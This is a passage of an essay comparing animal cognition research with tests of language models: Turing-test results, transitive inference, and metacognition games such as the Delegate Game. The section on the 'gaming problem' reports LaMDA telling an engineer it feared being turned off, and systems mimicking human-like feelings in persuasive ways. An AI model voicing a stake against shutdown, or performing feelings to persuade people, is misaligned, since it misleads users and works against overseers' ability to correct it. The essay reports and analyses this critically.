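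A more practical problem is that nobody could build the machine. Even if the judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each turn, there would be 1,000⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ possible series of remarks over fifty turns, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Drew McDermott, whom the encyclopedia cites, put the number of entries needed for fifty exchanges at about 10²²²⁷⁸. Copeland therefore argues that Block's machine would refute a definition of thinking but not a claim about machines that could exist. A real machine that held up through long and unpredictable conversations could not have stored all its replies, so it would have to work out at least some of them.

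Language models are large but minute compared with Block's table, so they cannot be looking up whole conversations. They may still repeat memorised passages or rely on shallow patterns in a particular task, and a good conversation may not reveal whether they are doing either. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber tries to reconcile philosophers' objections to the test with the feeling that it would be mere orneriness to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. Treating the test as evidence largely reconciles the two. Passing is a good reason to think that a machine is doing more than lookup, but researchers have to study the mechanism or vary the problems to find out what else it is doing.

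A description of a mechanism can also be too crude to show whether a system reasons. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) discusses the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together according to probabilities. He points out that, at a similar level of description, a human brain fires neurons, so concluding from the description alone that the models cannot reason would repeat the redescription fallacy. We do know that Block's machine isn't reasoning, because its designers have told us everything that happens between the question and the answer.

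### How the two predictions turned out

By 2000, computers performed far worse than Turing had predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that fairly simple questions easily exposed the programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on his game. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in another, very small contest. Some people announced that it had passed the test, though a program called PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991.

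Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In their trials, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then had to say which was the person. In some trials, the researchers told the language model to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also tested ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that finds key words in a message and fits them into stock replies. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, for example, ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father.

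| System | How often judges took it for the human | How often judges were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% | 79% |

Turing's prediction allowed the judge to be right up to 70% of the time, so GPT-4.5 met it even without a character to play. When it was given a character, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and Llama's 405 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, take up about 6,500 times the storage he expected.

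The results also show why winning the game differs from thinking. Giving GPT-4.5 a character doubled its success, though it presumably did not make the model better at reasoning. GPT-4o can write programs and solve mathematical problems, yet it did slightly worse than ELIZA. Judges were looking for signs of a human, and a polite, well-informed assistant does not sound much like one. Talking to a volunteer for five minutes is also an easy version of the test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing said in 1952 that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass the unrestricted version.

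His prediction about language is harder to assess. In Livengood and Sytsma's survey, run before ChatGPT appeared, most people still said that a machine could not think. For *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues studied more than 20 billion words of English-language news and found that journalists seldom use mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject. The most common such verb for AI was "needs", with 661 examples, and for ChatGPT it was "knows", with only 32. Many of these uses imply little about minds, since "AI needs data" is much like "a car needs petrol". Freire and colleagues point out that ordinary verbs can also have an effect, as when "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" leads the reader to imagine somebody speaking.

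Turing's prediction covered both the use of words and educated opinion, and Rapaport thinks the two have diverged. He says that some ordinary users treat language models as intelligent, while some experts deny that the models have passed the test or have important features of intelligence. People who say that a model is thinking may mean no more by it than when they say that a slow computer is thinking. They can also expect to be contradicted. Giancotti, in *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking*, describes a long argument on the programmers' forum Hacker News about a blogger who opposed any use of words such as "thinking" for language models. One commenter felt that "thinking" went too far but that talk of choosing the next word understated what the models can do, and asked for a new term. Giancotti doubts that one would help. Biologists who disliked saying that eyes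 evolved "so that" animals could see got a new word, "teleonomy", about half a century ago, but most people have never used it.

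## Transitive inference: one reasoning test for animals and language models

Researchers can learn more about how language models work by testing them for a particular kind of reasoning than by inventing a new word for what they do. For example, researchers have looked in both animals and language models for transitive inference, such as working out that Ann is taller than Carol from the facts that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol.

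The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought children could not solve transitive inference problems until they were about seven. In 1971 Bryant and Trabasso suggested that younger children could manage the logic but forgot the facts. They drilled children on pairs of coloured rods until the children remembered which rod in each pair was longer. Even four-year-olds could then compare two rods they had never seen together. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) describes how researchers adapted this method for animals, using food in place of words.

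### Why the test uses B and D

The test needs five items, usually arbitrary shapes, colours or smells, which researchers label A to E. In training, the animal sees only neighbouring items together, and it gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Once it does this reliably, the researchers offer it B and D, a pair it has never seen. If it has worked out that the items form an order, it should choose B.

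Other new pairs would show much less. Choosing A always brought food in training and choosing E never did, so an animal could prefer A to C, or C to E, without comparing anything. But choosing B or D brought food in one of its two training pairs and not in the other. B and D are also the only two items that are neither neighbours nor at an end of the series, and a series of three or four items would have no such pair.

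McGonigle and Chalmers first gave animals this test in 1977. Their squirrel monkeys chose between containers that differed in colour and weight. *Processing of ordinality and transitivity by chimps Pan troglodytes* (Boysen, 1993) reports that the monkeys did about as well as young children. *Transitive inference in non-human animals* (Vasconcelos, 2008) lists the study among many experiments in which the average preference for B was never below 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

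McGonigle and Chalmers also offered the monkeys three different items at once. The monkeys took the highest item 78% of the time, the middle one 22% and the lowest 1%, whereas a monkey that knew the order should always have taken the highest. Bryson and Leong (2006), in *Primate errors in transitive ‘inference’*, describe an earlier model that comes close to these figures even though the monkeys in it don't rank the items. In the model, a monkey has a list of rules such as "take A" and "avoid D", and follows the first one that applies. "Avoid D" is enough to make it choose B over D. If it sees B, C and D, however, it avoids D and picks at random between B and C. When "take" and "avoid" rules each decide half of the three-item choices, the monkey should take the highest item 75% of the time, the middle one 25% and the lowest never.

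Pigeons pass the five-item test too. In *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons* (1991), von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues reported training six birds to peck at white shapes on a black background. Two birds did not learn the pairs. The other four needed 125 sessions, or at least 5,000 trials, to learn four pairs. They then chose B over D 87.5% of the time, although neither choice brought food during the test. With pairs of unfamiliar shapes they scored 52.5%, close to chance, so they were probably not picking up cues from the apparatus.

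### How B can win without any reasoning

Von Fersen and colleagues explained the result without concluding that the pigeons had reasoned. They proposed that each shape gains value from the food it brings, plus a little from the better shape beside it. B appeared next to A, which always brought food, while D appeared next to C, which brought food only half the time. B could therefore gain more value from A than D could from C.

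They expressed this as a formula, in which *a* is the fraction of value that passes from one shape to the other:

value of an item = its direct value + *a* × value of its better partner

Suppose *a* is 0.1, and an item's direct value is 2 if choosing it always brings food, 1 if it brings food half the time, and 0 if it never does.

| Item | Direct value | Better partner | Value from partner | Total |
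| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | None | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | A | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | B | 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 | 1.12 |
| D | 1 | C | 0.1 × 1.12 = 0.112 | 1.112 |
| E | 0 | D | 0.1 × 1.112 = 0.1112 | 0.1112 |

B is worth 1.2 and D is worth 1.112, so a pigeon that pecks the more valuable shape will choose B without needing to know that C comes between them.

The theory also predicts which pairs will produce more mistakes. If a bigger difference in value makes a choice easier, pigeons should do best on A–B and D–E, where the differences are 0.8 and about 1, and worse on B–C and C–D, where the differences are 0.08 and 0.008. The pigeons did do better on the end pairs. B and D differ by 0.088, so the new pair should be easier than either of the middle pairs from training. The pigeons did better on B–D than on some of the pairs they had practised.

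Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect, meaning that items further apart in the series are easier to compare. It is evidence against the idea that animals recall "B beats C" and "C beats D" and then combine them. An animal that did this would have two chances to make a mistake, so it should find B–D harder than either trained pair. But the effect does not rule out other reasoning about order. An animal that pictures the items along a line should also find distant items easier to tell apart.

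### Telling the two explanations apart

Zentall and a colleague tested whether value passes between items that do not form a series, as the theory predicts. They trained pigeons on two unconnected pairs. Choosing A over B always brought food, choosing C over D brought food half the time, and choosing B or D never did. The pigeons later preferred B to D, although nothing in their training put B above D. This is good evidence that value transfer occurs, but it may not be the whole explanation. Weaver and colleagues set up a full series in which A was worth no more than C, and their pigeons still preferred B to D.

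A longer series provides a stricter test. Allen (2006), in *Transitive inference in animals*, recommends training animals on seven items and testing them on C against E. In training, C was paired with the better item B, and E with the better item D. B and D brought food equally often, so under value transfer C can gain more than E only because B gained value from A and passed some of it on. By the formula, the difference in value between C and E is *a* times the difference between B and D, or a tenth as large in the example. Because the theory keeps *a* below 0.5, it always predicts a much weaker preference for C over E than for B over D. Von Fersen and colleagues found that pigeons also made transitive choices in a seven-item series, which the theory can explain if very small differences in value are enough to guide choice.

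Researchers can also reward a low-ranking item heavily. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, had macaques practise choosing F over G before they learned the series from A to G. If the monkeys had relied on accumulated reward, a strong preference for F should have disrupted what they learned next. It did not, and after experience with several series the monkeys came to expect that unfamiliar items would be better than F. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* describes a similar experiment in which animals still chose B over D after extra training on D over E. These results are hard to explain by reward alone.

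Some animals make transitive choices without any reward from the experimenter. Allen describes hens that watched a stranger fight the hen that dominated them. The watchers never attacked a stranger that had won, but they were much more likely to attack and beat one that had lost. The hens needed to see only one fight, whereas the pigeons needed thousands of trials. Perhaps hens learn about rank faster because it matters to them, or because a fight indicates an order more clearly than food for pecking a shape does.

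Vasconcelos concluded in 2008 that reward history explained the animal results better than inference. The macaque experiments cast doubt on that as a general conclusion, but it may be right about some species. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, the bees showed no preference between B and D, and their reward history explained their choices. Individuals within a species may also differ. Research at Drake University, described in *relational learning*, found that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired transitive choices only in pigeons that were not relying on reward values.

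People do not necessarily use reasoning to choose B over D either. Zentall describes an experiment where adults learned the pairs by trial and error, without knowing what the task was about. They reliably chose B, but those who had noticed the order did no better than those who had not. Like Pfungst's volunteers, they may have relied on associations they were unaware of.

### Five principles for testing language models

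Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test language models should learn from this kind of research. They had presented an earlier version in 2024 as *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*. They recommend five principles:

1. Researchers should design controls as though they were trying to prove themselves wrong. Chimpanzees in one experiment scored over 90% at choosing a picture that matched a sample, but controls revealed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose and were not looking for a match.
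2. They should vary the materials. Pigeons given 24 pictures in a matching task memorised the answers, while pigeons given up to 768 learned the general rule.
3. They should study how a subject fails, as well as how often.
4. They should distinguish what a subject does from how it does it. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their young, and less often as the young grow up. Biologists can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that meerkats have any idea what their young know.
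5. They should suit the test to the subject and take its limits into account. A fish's failure to ride a bicycle shows nothing about its intelligence.

The principles pull against each other to some extent. A researcher who makes a test easier for an unusual subject may also open up a shortcut, which is why the fifth principle needs the first. (Under the third, Rane and colleagues also recommend Morgan's canon, though they read it as the preference for simple explanations that Morgan rejected.)

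### GPT-4o on transitive inference

Rane and colleagues applied these principles to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In their first experiment, they gave it six statements linking seven items (for example, that one animal is bigger than another) and asked it to compare every possible pair. They sometimes wrote "bigger than" and sometimes used the symbol ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or strings of eight random characters.

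Their second experiment was closer to the ones on pigeons. GPT-4o received general instructions and then had to choose between two neutral words, with no statement about how they were related. After each choice it learned only whether it was correct. It had ten trials on each of six neighbouring pairs, and then the researchers tested it on new pairs such as B and F. They repeated the experiment ten times with different pairings. The version of *Position* submitted for review gives these scores:

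| What GPT-4o had to compare | How it learned the order | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A with C, or B with D, in a simple question | Statements | 100% |
| Animals in their true order of size | Statements | 97% |
| Random strings | Statements | 92% |
| Animals in the reverse order | Statements | 78% |
| Neutral words | "Correct" or "incorrect" after each choice | 40%, about chance |

GPT-4o did worst when the statements contradicted what it had learned about animals in training. It presumably sometimes answered from its knowledge that elephants are bigger than mice, even though the statements implied the opposite. People make similar mistakes when a valid argument leads to a conclusion they know is false. This kind of failure suggests that other knowledge interfered, not that GPT-4o was unable to draw the inference.

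The random strings are more informative because GPT-4o could not have learned from its training data which of them was "bigger", so it had to use the statements. But if the statements were in order, with A and B first and F and G last, it could have answered correctly without reasoning about them, by choosing whichever string appeared earlier. Shuffling the statements would remove this shortcut.

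In the experiments with statements, GPT-4o made some of the same kinds of mistakes as animals. It did better on neighbouring pairs near the ends of the series than on those in the middle, and it tended to be more accurate when two items were further apart (the distance effect). These similarities don't show that it worked in the same way as a pigeon or a person. Value transfer and a mental line would both produce the distance effect, and a language model might also produce it by using the positions of words in the list.

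Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences, mainly because it did no better than chance in the second experiment. That seems too strong. GPT-4o learned each neighbouring pair within three to five trials, but those pairs did not logically imply an order. Vasconcelos discusses this objection to the animal test. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. Similarly, an experimenter who has rewarded A over B, B over C and C over D could go on to reward D over A, so a subject that treats the pairs as separate facts makes no logical mistake.

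The results do show that GPT-4o didn't spontaneously treat the words as a series, whereas many animals seem to treat shapes that way. Researchers could follow up by telling the model that the words have a fixed order and testing whether it can then find that order from feedback. If it could, the problem would have been in how it understood the task. The scores also apply only to a 2024 model, so newer models would need separate tests.

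### Dogs, containers and long sums

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz defend a broader use of animal research. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, the idea that systems with very different structures can have cognition if their parts are arranged in the right way, and they want cognitive scientists to find out what that arrangement is. They describe cognition in terms of learning, memory and decision-making that produce flexible behaviour, which researchers can look for in a machine.

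They think it is as easy to underrate a system as to overrate it, and use dogs as an example. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward there and showed the dog that the container was empty. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the reward. Several other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

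Language models have had a similar problem with long sums. They receive text in tokens, which may contain several digits, and the way software splits a number into tokens can make it harder to add. If the software groups digits in threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 becomes 890 and 12. The groups do not line up, because the 7 stands for seven units while the 12 includes a ten. Grouping from the right gives 1, 234 and 567 for the first number and 89 and 012 for the second, so thousands line up with thousands. Voudouris and colleagues report that this change can make models much more accurate.

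This change to the test is fair because it removes an obstacle without giving away any of the answer. Showing the model how to do each step would be less fair, since success might then depend on the help. Likewise, researchers can remove the container that distracts the dogs, but if they also point to the reward, they are no longer testing whether the dog remembers its location.

As examples of the opposite mistake, Voudouris and colleagues mention Clever Hans and programs that recognise objects in photographs. Some of these programs are as accurate as people on ordinary pictures but fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice, so they probably do not recognise objects as people do.

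### Putting machines and children in the same arena

The Animal-AI Testbed applies methods from animal research more directly. Its tasks are set in a simulated three-dimensional world, where an AI system has to move around and find rewards. The 2019 version had 300 tasks in 12 categories, including tool use, waiting for a better reward and judging numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues compared AI systems with children aged six to ten. The children and the AI systems did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were better at keeping track of hidden objects and taking a detour to reach a reward.

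Those AI systems had learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, much as animals learn from rewards. Researchers have since connected language models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the same environment. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children still did better. A language model has to turn its input into a series of written commands, so it may fail because it steers poorly rather than because it has lost track of a hidden object. An easy task that requires the same steering but hides nothing would help to distinguish these two causes.

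### Does the same test measure the same thing?

Some people think tests designed for animals are a poor way to study language models. *Position* describes their argument that language models use so much data and computing power, and depend so heavily on language, that they are too different from any living thing for the comparison to be useful. Rane and colleagues reply that animals also differ enormously from one another, and researchers have found methods that work across them. For example, experimenters have tested transitive inference in apes, fish and wasps.

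This defends the methods well, but it does not show that the same score means the same thing in different systems. The pigeons' brains changed over about 5,000 trials, giving the shapes time to gain and share value. GPT-4o's weights did not change during its 60 training trials, but it could consult a written record of earlier trials, which the pigeons could not. GPT-4o therefore could not have come to choose B by exactly the process that von Fersen and colleagues proposed for pigeons. A pigeon could pass by using values while a language model failed, even if neither had reasoned about order.

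But the same problem arises among animals, and researchers have ways to address it. When psychologists gave rats and monkeys a series of problems in which they had to learn which object hid a reward, the monkeys got better at learning new problems, while the rats hardly improved. Zentall points out that rats rely much more on smell than on sight. When experimenters used odours instead of objects, the rats improved almost as much as the monkeys had. The odour test looked different, but it was a better measure of the same ability to solve new problems of a familiar kind faster with practice.

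A similar comparison for transitive inference requires a definition of the ability being tested. Allen suggests that reasoning about order means building a representation of the whole series and using it to compare any two items. Animals and language models could each meet or fail to meet this definition, because it does not mention neurons, food or words. Choosing B is not enough to meet it, since a subject can do that by following values or a rule about D.

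Researchers can then look for evidence specific to that ability. Allen reports that rats with damage to the hippocampus could still learn the trained pairs but often failed on new ones such as B and D, which suggests that intact rats were using more than their memory of each pair. In a language model, researchers could look for internal activity that represents the order of the items, as others did for the board in Othello-GPT, and alter it to swap B and D. If the model then chose D over B, and its answers about other pairs changed to match the new order, that would be strong evidence that it had been using a representation of the series.

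## Declining a test when unsure: a measure that does not rely on self-report

Asking a language model whether it thinks would be much easier than looking inside it for a representation of a series, but the answer would be weak evidence either way because of how the model learned to give it.

People learn to use the word "think" partly by applying it to themselves. A language model learns it from human writing, which is full of first-person accounts of working things out, changing one's mind and having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The model can produce similar accounts whether or not anything similar happens inside it. Developers can also train it to say that it thinks or that it doesn't, as they can with feelings.

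Kristin Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch call the general form of this objection the gaming problem. They raised it about sentience, the capacity to feel, in an essay on YFile (2023), a news site of York University in Toronto. They say that gaming occurs when a system without feelings uses human-generated data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it has them. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it was afraid of being turned off. Those words would be evidence of fear if a person said them, but LaMDA's developers had designed it to write what a person might write, and its training data contained a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable.

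Nonverbal behaviour can be gamed too. Engineers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that senses when trainee doctors press too hard and makes a pained face modelled on human expressions. An animal that nurses a wound has not learned from human data what people find convincing, so its behaviour is better evidence of pain than the robot's face.

The gaming problem applies to a model's statements about its own thinking, but not to all of its behavior. To test whether a system knows anything about its own knowledge, researchers therefore need a task that rewards using this self-knowledge, not describing it. Animal researchers had to invent such tasks because their subjects could not talk.

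### Monkeys that turn down a memory test

Metacognition is psychologists' term for monitoring and controlling one's own mental processes. A quiz contestant uses it when they pass on a question because they can tell they don't know the answer.

*Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) describes a test of this ability in rhesus monkeys that Robert Hampton published in 2001. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, could touch one icon to take a memory test or another to decline it. If it took the test, it got a peanut for picking the original picture out of four. If it declined, it got a food it liked less. On some trials it had to take the test.

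If the monkeys could tell when they had forgotten the picture, they should have been more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time, and otherwise guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right. On compulsory tests it will score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 25% = 62.5%. On tests it chooses, it will score 100% if it declines whenever it has forgotten, but still 62.5% if it declines at random. Declining some tests therefore shows very little unless the monkey also scores higher on the tests it chooses than on compulsory ones.

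Hampton found the difference. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, the monkeys became less accurate as the delay grew longer, and they declined tests after long delays. When they were free to decline, however, they remained accurate even after long delays. A rule to decline after a long wait could not alone have produced this result, because it would not have picked out the trials on which they had forgotten.

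Hampton also included trials on which no picture appeared before the delay. The monkeys declined these more often than normal trials, and did so from the first session, before they had much chance to learn that they usually failed them. They also had to decide whether to take the test before they saw the four pictures, so they could not have declined because they were hesitating between the pictures.

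### Rats and the length of a noise

In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) reported a similar experiment with eight rats. The rats learned to press one lever after a short burst of noise and another after a long one. Short noises lasted 2 to 3.6 seconds and long ones 4.4 to 8 seconds, according to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*. The noises closest to the middle, at 3.6 and 4.4 seconds, were the hardest to classify.

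On two-thirds of the trials, a rat could poke its nose into one hole after the noise to take the test or another to decline it. On the rest, it had to take the test. It got six food pellets for pressing the correct lever, none for pressing the wrong one and three for declining. The rats declined more often after the hard noises, and they were less accurate on hard tests they had to take than on those they chose to take. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats "know when they do not know the answer".

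A critical blog post, *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), quotes the paper as reporting that five of the eight rats took the test about 98% of the time, so the result depends on the other three. The post also points out that the rewards gave the rats little reason to decline. A rat that pressed a lever at random would be right half the time and earn three pellets on average, the same as for declining. A rat with even a faint idea of the answer would earn more on average by always taking the test. The five rats may therefore have been behaving sensibly, which would make the experiment a poor test of whether they knew when they were unsure.

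### Can an animal decline without knowing that it is unsure?

The usual associative reply is that animals learn to decline difficult stimuli as they learn any other response that brings food. *Metacognition in the rat*, a version of the blog post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple form of this reply. The rats may have learned to sort noises into short, medium and long, and learned that declining a medium noise brings three pellets. When a rat heard a medium noise and could not decline, neither lever would be right for that category, so it would press one at random and do badly.

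J. David Smith and colleagues proposed a more precise version in 2008. In their model, as Foote explains it, a rat's tendency to press the "short" lever is strongest for very short noises and fades as noises get longer. Its tendency to press the "long" lever is strongest for very long noises and fades as they get shorter. Because declining always brings some food, the rat also has a weak tendency to decline, which is the same for every noise. The rat does whatever it has the strongest tendency to do. It declines when a noise is near the middle of the range because both lever tendencies are then weaker than the tendency to decline.

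This explains why rats decline hard tests and why they are more accurate on the tests they choose. A 3.6-second noise will not seem equally long to a rat every time. Suppose it sounds like 3 seconds on one trial and 4 on another. On the first trial, the rat has a fairly strong tendency to press "short", so it takes the test and is right. On the second, it declines. If it has to take the test on trials like the second, it will often be wrong. It will therefore score higher on chosen tests than on compulsory ones, even though it responds only to how long the noise seemed, not to its own uncertainty.

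Foote designed a new experiment to avoid this problem. Instead of declining the test for food, rats could choose to hear the noise again before taking it. On some trials they had to hear it again. If rats ask for a repeat when they are unsure, they should choose repeats mostly on trials where they are doing badly, while compulsory repeats should also fall on trials where they already know the answer. Accuracy on hard noises should therefore be higher after compulsory repeats, and it was. Foote reports that models without metacognition do not predict this result, and a simulation of one such model supported that conclusion.

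The evidence on rats is still mixed. In a pilot study, *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, the four rats tested did not seek out information when they needed it. The paper notes that other studies have found evidence of metacognition in rats, and that early experiments on pigeons failed but later ones with different tasks succeeded. The pilot result may therefore reflect the task more than the rats' abilities.

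The case for monkeys is stronger because researchers have tested the associative explanation in several ways. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews this work. In some experiments, researchers gave the rewards and penalties for several trials together, which made it harder for a monkey to connect each response with its result. In others, monkeys that had learned to decline on one task also declined appropriately on a new one. One monkey continued to decline appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, even though it could not have learned from the screen that its memory was worse.

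When researchers changed the contrast of the pictures in a matching task, rhesus monkeys' confidence changed but their accuracy did not. People have similar illusions about how well they know things. Temporarily disrupting parts of the frontal cortex impaired monkeys' judgements of their own memories without impairing their performance on the memory test. The processes that produce and assess an answer therefore seem to be partly separate, which is hard to explain if declining is just another response to the picture.

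Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. The evidence for capuchin monkeys is less clear. In one experiment, they readily used a response for "intermediate" patterns, which brought a reward, but rarely used one for "uncertain", which did not. Subias and colleagues qualify the associative reply by noting that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge. Hampton (2019) modestly concludes that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive".

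### A game in which a language model can delegate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Ackerman first asked each model several hundred difficult questions and recorded its answers. One set had multiple-choice questions about science, and another asked for obscure facts without listing options. Ackerman also rewrote each set in the other's format, which made four sets.

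In the Delegate Game, the model then saw questions again and could either answer each one or pass it to a teammate. Its goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. Before the game, it saw 50 other questions and whether the teammate had answered them correctly, so it could judge how good the teammate was. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong, and describing its confidence does not improve the team's score.

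A model might delegate questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled statistically for the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question, the proportion of characters that were not letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. With these controls, Ackerman measured how closely a model's decision to answer was related to whether it had been right the first time, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

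Most of the models showed some effect, but few showed it on all four sets of questions. Across 17 models and model settings from six companies, the strongest correlation was 0.3, so earlier correctness accounted for at most about 9% of the variation in the decisions that the other factors left unexplained. Newer models generally did better than older ones, though the newest in the study came out in August 2025.

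Correctness is only a rough sign of confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong or can guess correctly. For models whose probabilities for each possible answer were available, Ackerman could measure confidence more directly. A model that gives one answer a probability of 97% is much more certain than one that gives four answers 25% each. On the multiple-choice questions, this measure of certainty predicted most of these models' decisions, and the relationship reached nearly 0.5 in the best case. The models could not see these probabilities, but they may have used earlier internal activity related to them.

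Some models had such strong habits that their decisions revealed little about what they knew. OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, tended to answer for themselves, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate that had got every question right. These models resemble the five rats that almost never declined the test. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to do better than either member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

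Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were that they would get a question right. Compared with their decisions in the game, these reports were generally more closely related to how hard a question looked and less closely to the models' measured certainty. Claude Opus 4.1 explained some of its decisions, but its explanations were often inconsistent and were very weak evidence of what it knew. Although it had received no feedback on its 50 practice questions, it claimed in one explanation that it had got 32 right and in another that it had got 32 wrong.

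### Has the model just learned which questions are hard?

Language models learn from text in which people describe some subjects, such as quantum mechanics, as hard and others, such as capital cities, as easy. A model could use these descriptions to guess which questions it will get wrong, without any information about its own state. The gaming problem can therefore affect a model's choices as well as its words. It doesn't arise for Hampton's monkeys, which had no such descriptions to learn from.

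Ackerman tried to control for this too, by having the models that reported probabilities estimate what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer to each question. After controlling for this estimate and other factors, the models' certainty still helped to predict their decisions. But the estimates and other surface features often predicted the decisions as well as certainty did, or better, so the objection seems to be right about part of the models' behavior.

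The models sometimes used the surface features badly. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were mismatched with performance in this way. A model might make this mistake if it followed common ideas about difficulty, but not if it knew its own abilities thoroughly.

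Statistical controls remove only the cues that researchers have measured. Ackerman acknowledges that some cues may remain, and that developers may have trained some models to identify the subjects they do well in. Such a model would be like a student who avoids geography questions because a teacher said they were bad at geography. The student knows something true about their own ability, but may not be able to tell whether they know the capital of Mongolia.

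A stronger test would change what a model has been trained on without changing the questions. Researchers could invent facts about the residents of two imaginary towns, for example, and train one copy of a model on each town. Both copies would then play the Delegate Game with questions about both towns. If each copy answered the questions about its own town and delegated the rest, the wording could not explain the difference, because both copies would get the same questions. The researchers would also need to mix the two towns' residents together and leave out the towns' names, so that neither copy could succeed just by recognising a familiar place. The questions about the other town would be equivalent to Hampton's trials with no picture, where the monkeys had nothing to remember.

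### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

A person can know that they know a word without being able to say it. Ackerman therefore designed a second task, the Second Chance Game, to test whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. Ackerman tells it, sometimes falsely, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and then choose something else.

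Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of the request has changed. To measure this, Ackerman also told them that their answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong than when told their answer had been lost.

They might have done so by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming more erratic, so Ackerman checked for each. A model that picked at random should have been no more accurate than chance on questions it had originally got wrong, and one that picked implausible options should not have favoured its original second choice. A model that had become more erratic should have spread its probabilities more widely over the answers. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of these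 explained.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They were also more likely to change an answer if they had been uncertain about it. We would expect the reverse from a person who remembers or can predict their answer and wants to avoid it, because a confident answer should be the easiest to predict. The models were therefore probably not doing anything much like a person thinking "I would have said B, so I'll say C".

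OpenAI's models did well on this game although several delegated poorly, so the two games seem to measure different abilities. A model may predict its answer well without making good use of its confidence in that answer, and the reverse may be true of other models.

### Being unsure and knowing that one is unsure

When an animal or a language model passes a well-controlled version of these tests, it uses information about its own knowledge to decide what to do. A thermometer, by contrast, measures a room's temperature but does nothing differently when its reading is unreliable.

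Subias and colleagues describe a further question, pressed by the psychologist Josef Perner, about whether the subject knows that it is unsure or is just in a state of being unsure. Peter Carruthers, who explained surprise without appealing to beliefs about beliefs, explains uncertainty in a similar way. An animal facing a hard test may choose the safe option because it feels anxious, without thinking about its own mind. Likewise, an internal signal might make a language model more likely to delegate without the model representing that signal as a sign of its own ignorance.

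Some researchers distinguish procedural metacognition, in which something like a feeling of uncertainty guides behaviour, from declarative metacognition, in which the subject has a concept of knowledge and can apply it to itself. The opt-out tests provide evidence of the first. Malcolm's dog would need something closer to the second to *have the thought* that the cat is in the oak, because Malcolm required it to be aware of its own awareness. The tests do not show whether a monkey or a model meets that condition, or whether being unsure feels like anything to either.

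Failing the tests would not show that a subject cannot think. People who are badly overconfident still reason, and may reason well about everything except their own chances of being right. A model could likewise combine two facts to infer a third without having any usable signal of its own confidence.

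## ChatGPT: must a thinker be rational?

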